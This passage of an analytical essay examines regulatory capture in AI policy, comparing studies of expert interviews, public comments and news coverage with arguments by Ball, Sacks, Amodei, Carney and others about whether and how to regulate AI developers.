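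The paper's remedy for this is earlier access, and it suggests consumer empowerment programmes as one way to provide it. The idea for these programmes comes from the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz's 2013 work on insurance regulation. They help consumers' representatives take part in a regulator's work, for instance by giving them a formal role or paying their costs. Such help is needed because a rule may be worth millions to one company but only a few dollars to each customer, so only the company sends an expert. The paper doesn't describe a programme for AI or define who counts as a consumer when a system affects people who never use it. Earlier access may also do little for civil society groups that have nobody to send, unless they receive independent funding.

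Notice and comment is open to everyone, but it normally begins only after an agency has a draft. Agencies can publish a request for information before drafting anything, which comes closer to the access the interviewee wanted.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied who uses these openings and what they bring. They gathered comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, a docket being the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They then removed submissions shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. With the help of language models, they extracted every source that a comment cited and compared types of commenter, adjusting for length:

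| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. If companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, one would expect businesses to cite more research than universities. Tran and colleagues see little sign that public comments alone serve as a means of information capture.

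That conclusion seems right for the business category, but industry also includes trade associations, which often represent the same firms and cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. The researchers suggest that companies speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. Citation counts also don't measure what companies withhold, and withholding was the interviewees' main complaint about information management. A company that withheld its test results would appear in the data only as a commenter with few sources.

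About 55% of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues see more risk of information capture in this group than in industry as a whole.

The study measured the evidence that commenters supplied but not their influence, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Findings from other areas of regulation are mixed. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. A 2026 study by Alexander Love covered 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Businesses might therefore cite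 less evidence and still get more of what they want, especially if they have already made their case in private.

The researchers also excluded 10,452 comments for length, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals, because short comments rarely contain much substance. That is probably true if substance means evidence, but the exclusion means the study reveals little about most members of the public who commented. People can still use a short comment to tell an agency that someone lost a job because of a system, even if they cite nothing.

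Public consultation takes time, and companies keep releasing new models while an agency works through the comments. Deshpande and his co-authors acknowledge that consultation can slow policy down and call for research into quicker methods. A company that would prefer no rule benefits from each extra month of consultation, even if the agency rejects all its comments.

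## Whether the risk of capture is a reason not to regulate

The remedies so far take for granted that AI regulation is worth protecting from industry. Some critics of regulation start from the same worry about capture and conclude that government should hold back. Their argument has three steps:

1. Industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them.
2. Captured rules protect large, established firms from competitors.
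3. New AI rules will therefore do more harm than good.

The first two steps go back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Wei and colleagues note that influence over a regulator can help established firms fix prices as well as keep out competitors. A strict licence is expensive for these firms too, but losing customers to a newcomer may cost more.

The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines. In 40 years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). But the Board could refuse a newcomer outright, while many proposals for regulating AI only add costs, such as audit fees. The example is therefore a better argument against licensing AI developers than against requiring them to report incidents.

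Stigler's theory isn't enough to justify not regulating. A licence can protect established firms and also prevent accidents, so someone has to compare the two effects. The argument against regulating also assumes that the public would be better off without new rules, although companies can lobby to prevent new rules too.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, makes a more careful version of the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball draws on public choice economics, in which economists treat regulators as people with their own incentives and study what a rule is likely to achieve, whatever it was intended to do. On this view, capture can happen without corruption, because officials deal with the same companies repeatedly, know less than the companies do about a complex technology, and find it hard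 not to defer to them.

Unlike many critics, Ball expects the main problem to come from groups other than AI companies. Ball says technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and that far more groups outside the industry have reasons to interfere. AI threatens the business of lawyers, schools, healthcare providers and media companies. A single agency with power over AI would give all of them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Ball cites a Nevada Senate bill as an example of rules that would require a licensed professional to review AI work that competes with the profession.

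Wei and colleagues excluded special interests outside the AI industry from their study, so their remedies don't address the danger those interests pose. One remedy, earlier access for groups outside industry, could even increase that danger, because it would also help professions that want to protect their incomes.

Ball also has practical objections. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them adequately even when both parties support their work. For example, the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan backing but lacks the money to do its job well. Companies might also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

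Ball proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, so none would have a monopoly on regulation. But Deshpande and his co-authors warn that industry can capture private regulators much as it can government ones. Developers might also shop around for a lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories did for auditors. Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom, and his proposal includes safeguards against it.

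Ball objects to a particular kind of regulator but does want oversight of the leading AI companies. In a later New York Times article, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, asked Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, called this regulatory capture too, and pointed out that Buchanan advises Anthropic. Even someone who opposes a central regulator for fear of capture can be accused of supporting capture when they back a different rule.

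### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a framework for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people
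- controls on the pace of the most advanced AI

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that government could have authority to block training or releases.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fearmongering", according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

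Suppose a law requires every developer to pay a fixed $2 million for an audit. The audit would add 0.2% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion on a model, but it would take 20% of a start-up's $10 million budget. The large company could gain this advantage even if nobody intended it and the company supported the audit for safety reasons.

Lawmakers could exempt small developers, and Amodei presents the plan as legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. But an exemption can fail in two ways. Ball points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold based on today's best models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. Companies can also lobby over the threshold. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry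 had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Sacks's point about costs is therefore a serious objection to a badly drafted law. It doesn't establish capture as the 2024 paper defines it, because that definition requires an actual policy outcome that harms the public. Congress had passed no new law when Sacks made the charge, so he was predicting capture. His prediction seems more plausible for the power to block training or releases than for risk assessments. The power to block resembles the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over new airlines. In a post on X, Amodei called equating regulation with capture "overly simplified".

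Timothy Carney objects to the word "capture" for a different reason. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he argues that big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it created them. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this can happen when lawmakers under public pressure lack expertise and so turn to the firms they want to regulate.

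Carney's point matters because a safeguard that protects an agency only after its creation may come too late. Wei and colleagues would count such early influence as agenda-setting. But knowing who wrote a rule isn't enough to tell whether it is bad.

Several other writers distrust the companies as much as Sacks and Carney do, but see the industry's self-interest as a reason for more regulation and stronger regulators. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects the view that no rules are needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective only because serious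 government penalties back them up.

There is also evidence that leaving a market alone doesn't always keep it competitive. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the United States never properly regulated the markets for data, cloud computing and search on which AI now depends, and that these became highly concentrated. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, the kind of body Ball opposes. Their history shows that large firms can become dominant without a licence to protect them, though it doesn't prove that an agency would have prevented this.

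### The authors' reply

Wei and colleagues answer the argument against regulation only briefly. In a statement on the paper's possible harmful effects, they worry that readers may conclude that capture is inevitable and that all AI regulation is "doomed to fail". They say they believe neither claim and that inferring either from their work would be unreasonable. They hope that documenting industry's methods will help people design policy that guards against harmful influence.

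Under their definition, weak or absent rules can also count as capture, so declining to regulate does not necessarily avoid it. Most interviewees feared this outcome more than excessive regulation. Examples from the interviews included exemptions for particular companies and laws that put duties on businesses using AI but none on its developers. One advocacy group executive feared that industry would limit regulation to self-regulation.

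Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that Stigler's theory applied. An executive at a US think tank said companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. An economist said such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

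The executive's reason is weaker now that AI companies have large businesses to protect. The economist's reason still applies to companies building the most advanced models, but less to the smaller developers that Sacks has in mind. The former congressional staffer described a motive close to Stigler's: large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

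Interviewees also gave more favourable explanations for companies' support of regulation. A policy analyst thought some firms sincerely put public health and safety first. The leader of a US think tank agreed that some support may be genuine, but said more self-interested companies could co-opt it. Grantmakers at a foundation thought large companies might back a rule when their competitors were doing something unpopular, for example with consumers' data. Wei and colleagues also cite reporting that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's public request for rules is therefore poor evidence of what it will lobby for once there is a bill.

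Protectionist rules were not what most of the interviewed experts feared in early 2024. This doesn't show that such rules are unlikely, because the study excluded current employees of AI developers and covered fears in a country with almost no AI rules to observe.

Deshpande and his co-authors do refute the claim that avoiding regulation avoids capture. If companies talk Congress out of a useful safety law, the absence of that law is itself a result of industry influence. But a legislator considering an audit law must still compare the law as it will probably emerge after lobbying with the situation without it, which lobbying also affects. A weak audit law might still catch some dangerous systems, or it might reassure the public while catching nothing. To justify a particular law, its supporters would need evidence that safeguards can keep it useful, and the 2024 paper has very little of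 that evidence.

### Watchdogs, reviewers and public advocates

Wei and colleagues list in a single sentence the safeguards researchers discuss most often: watchdogs, independent review of rules, and appointed advisory boards or public advocates. They don't say how any of these would work for AI, but the general ideas are familiar from other fields.

A watchdog monitors the regulator and reports when it neglects its job. To be useful, it needs access to the agency's records and enough expertise to recognise a bad decision. It also needs someone to act on its reports, since an agency that favours industry could ignore criticism.

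Deshpande and his co-authors cite work by Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz on independent review, in which a body outside the agency examines its rules. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, already reviews federal agencies' most important draft rules. A reviewer can ask why a draft exempts one group of companies or whether the evidence justifies its costs. However, a reviewer who sees only drafts won't notice when an agency fails to write a rule, which is the outcome most interviewees feared. To catch that kind of capture, the reviewer would also need the power to ask why an agency had not acted. A White House office also answers to the president, so companies with influence there may gain a second chance to weaken a rule.

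An advisory board brings outside experts into an agency's work, but Deshpande and his co-authors warn that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable capture. A public advocate has the clearer duty of arguing for people who have no lobbyist, but still needs staff and data to challenge a company's claims.

Gujarat's auditing trial is better evidence that redesigning a system can reduce industry influence. But the trial tested how auditors report pollution under an existing legal limit. A company that persuades lawmakers to set a looser limit can pass an honest audit, and none of the evidence in the 2024 paper shows how well watchdogs, reviewers or advocates would prevent that kind of influence.

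### The accusation as a weapon

A company can also use talk of capture to get rid of rules it dislikes. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture made during a debate can be premature, confusing or counterproductive. On the last point, they cite *Framing disruption*, L. Adler's 2021 study of taxis and ride-hailing in Boston. According to its subtitle, a "regulatory capture frame" legitimised the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire industry.

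This frame presents existing rules as favours to established firms. It can be persuasive because it is often partly true. Limits on taxi licences, for example, do protect the people who hold them. But the companies making the accusation may themselves benefit from removing the rules, including any that protect passengers. If the public ends up worse off, the deregulation is itself capture. Whether Boston's passengers ended up worse off is a separate question.

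The economist who dismissed barriers to entry raised the same example for AI, suggesting that AI companies might copy "the kind of Uber model", in which a company disrupts the taxi commissions until they have to legalise it. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations about AI, including one that Andreessen Horowitz made in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023. The firm later became a major funder of the super PAC Leading the Future.

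An accuser's self-interest doesn't make the accusation false, any more than Anthropic's self-interest makes Amodei's proposals bad. Sacks's argument about fixed costs would be just as strong or weak if an academic had made it. Asking what the accuser wants instead is a useful check. Someone worried that a rule protects large firms might ask for lower audit fees or a better threshold, while someone who proposes only repeal or delay should have to explain why the public would be safer.

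### Caution in 2024, emergency in 2026

Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think industry had captured US AI policy yet, though many were concerned about its influence. Deshpande and his co-authors caution against claiming that capture has already happened, partly because a false claim could be used to justify bad policy changes. They do not predict what would happen once rules were in place.

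Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much less cautious. They argue that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency. Their evidence is a list of 27 mechanisms and a count of how often these appear in 100 news articles:

| | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 17 expert interviews | 100 news articles |
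| Region | United States | Mainly the US, UK and EU |
| List of mechanisms | 15, in five groups | 27, in five categories |
| View of capture | Most interviewees saw none yet | An emergency |
| View of government | Mainly a target of influence | Often complicit |
| Main remedies | Expertise, independent funding, transparency, ethics rules, safeguards | Public campaigns, lawsuits, journalism, audits, labour organising |

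Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the researchers had built around capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation, sampled from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Two researchers read each article separately and noted any mechanisms. At first they agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, so they discussed the differences and settled on a final list.

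Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances in all. At least one mechanism appeared in every article from the first collection and in 64 of the 75 Reuters reports. The choice of articles made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the first collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The Reuters figure surely reflects what reporters can see more than how much companies lobby.

The researchers also found arguments accompanying these mechanisms. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Appeals to national interest came next, including the fear of losing an AI race, a fear the 2024 interviewees had also described.

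Neither paper measures how much policy the industry has captured. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. Many of the mechanisms they list, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or complaining that rules are unfair, would count only as attempts at influence under the 2024 definition. Their count is good evidence that reports of such conduct are common in news about AI regulation, but their use of the word "emergency" depends on their broader judgement about corporate power.

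Time explains only part of the disagreement. The earliest Reuters sample, from October 2023 to February 2024, includes the months when Wei was interviewing experts. Birhane and colleagues already found about two mechanisms per article in that sample, and about three in early 2025. The two groups were looking at some of the same events, but Wei's group reserved the word "capture" for harmful results, while Birhane's also used it for the methods.

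The 15 mechanisms miss one of the newer paper's most common categories, "elusion of law". This includes ignoring existing rules on privacy, copyright, labour or competition, or interpreting them in a self-serving way. A company doing this may not need to influence a policymaker. Better lobbying disclosure wouldn't stop it, but an enforcement agency with enough staff might.

The two papers' remedies differ largely because they rest on different views of government. Wei and colleagues want to strengthen public institutions so that they can resist industry. Birhane and colleagues support many similar measures, including transparency and conflict-of-interest rules, but think governments will struggle to introduce them once capture is well under way. Officials who benefit from close ties with industry have little reason to restrict those ties, so the pressure has to come from outside. Birhane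 and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2021 campaign that pushed the US government to support a temporary waiver of patent rules for Covid-related health technologies. They also cite strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion, and moderate evidence that it affects voting.

Deshpande and his co-authors acknowledge that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often failed to counter corporate power. They still call for stronger rules and enforcement in the public interest, rather than concluding that governments should leave AI alone.
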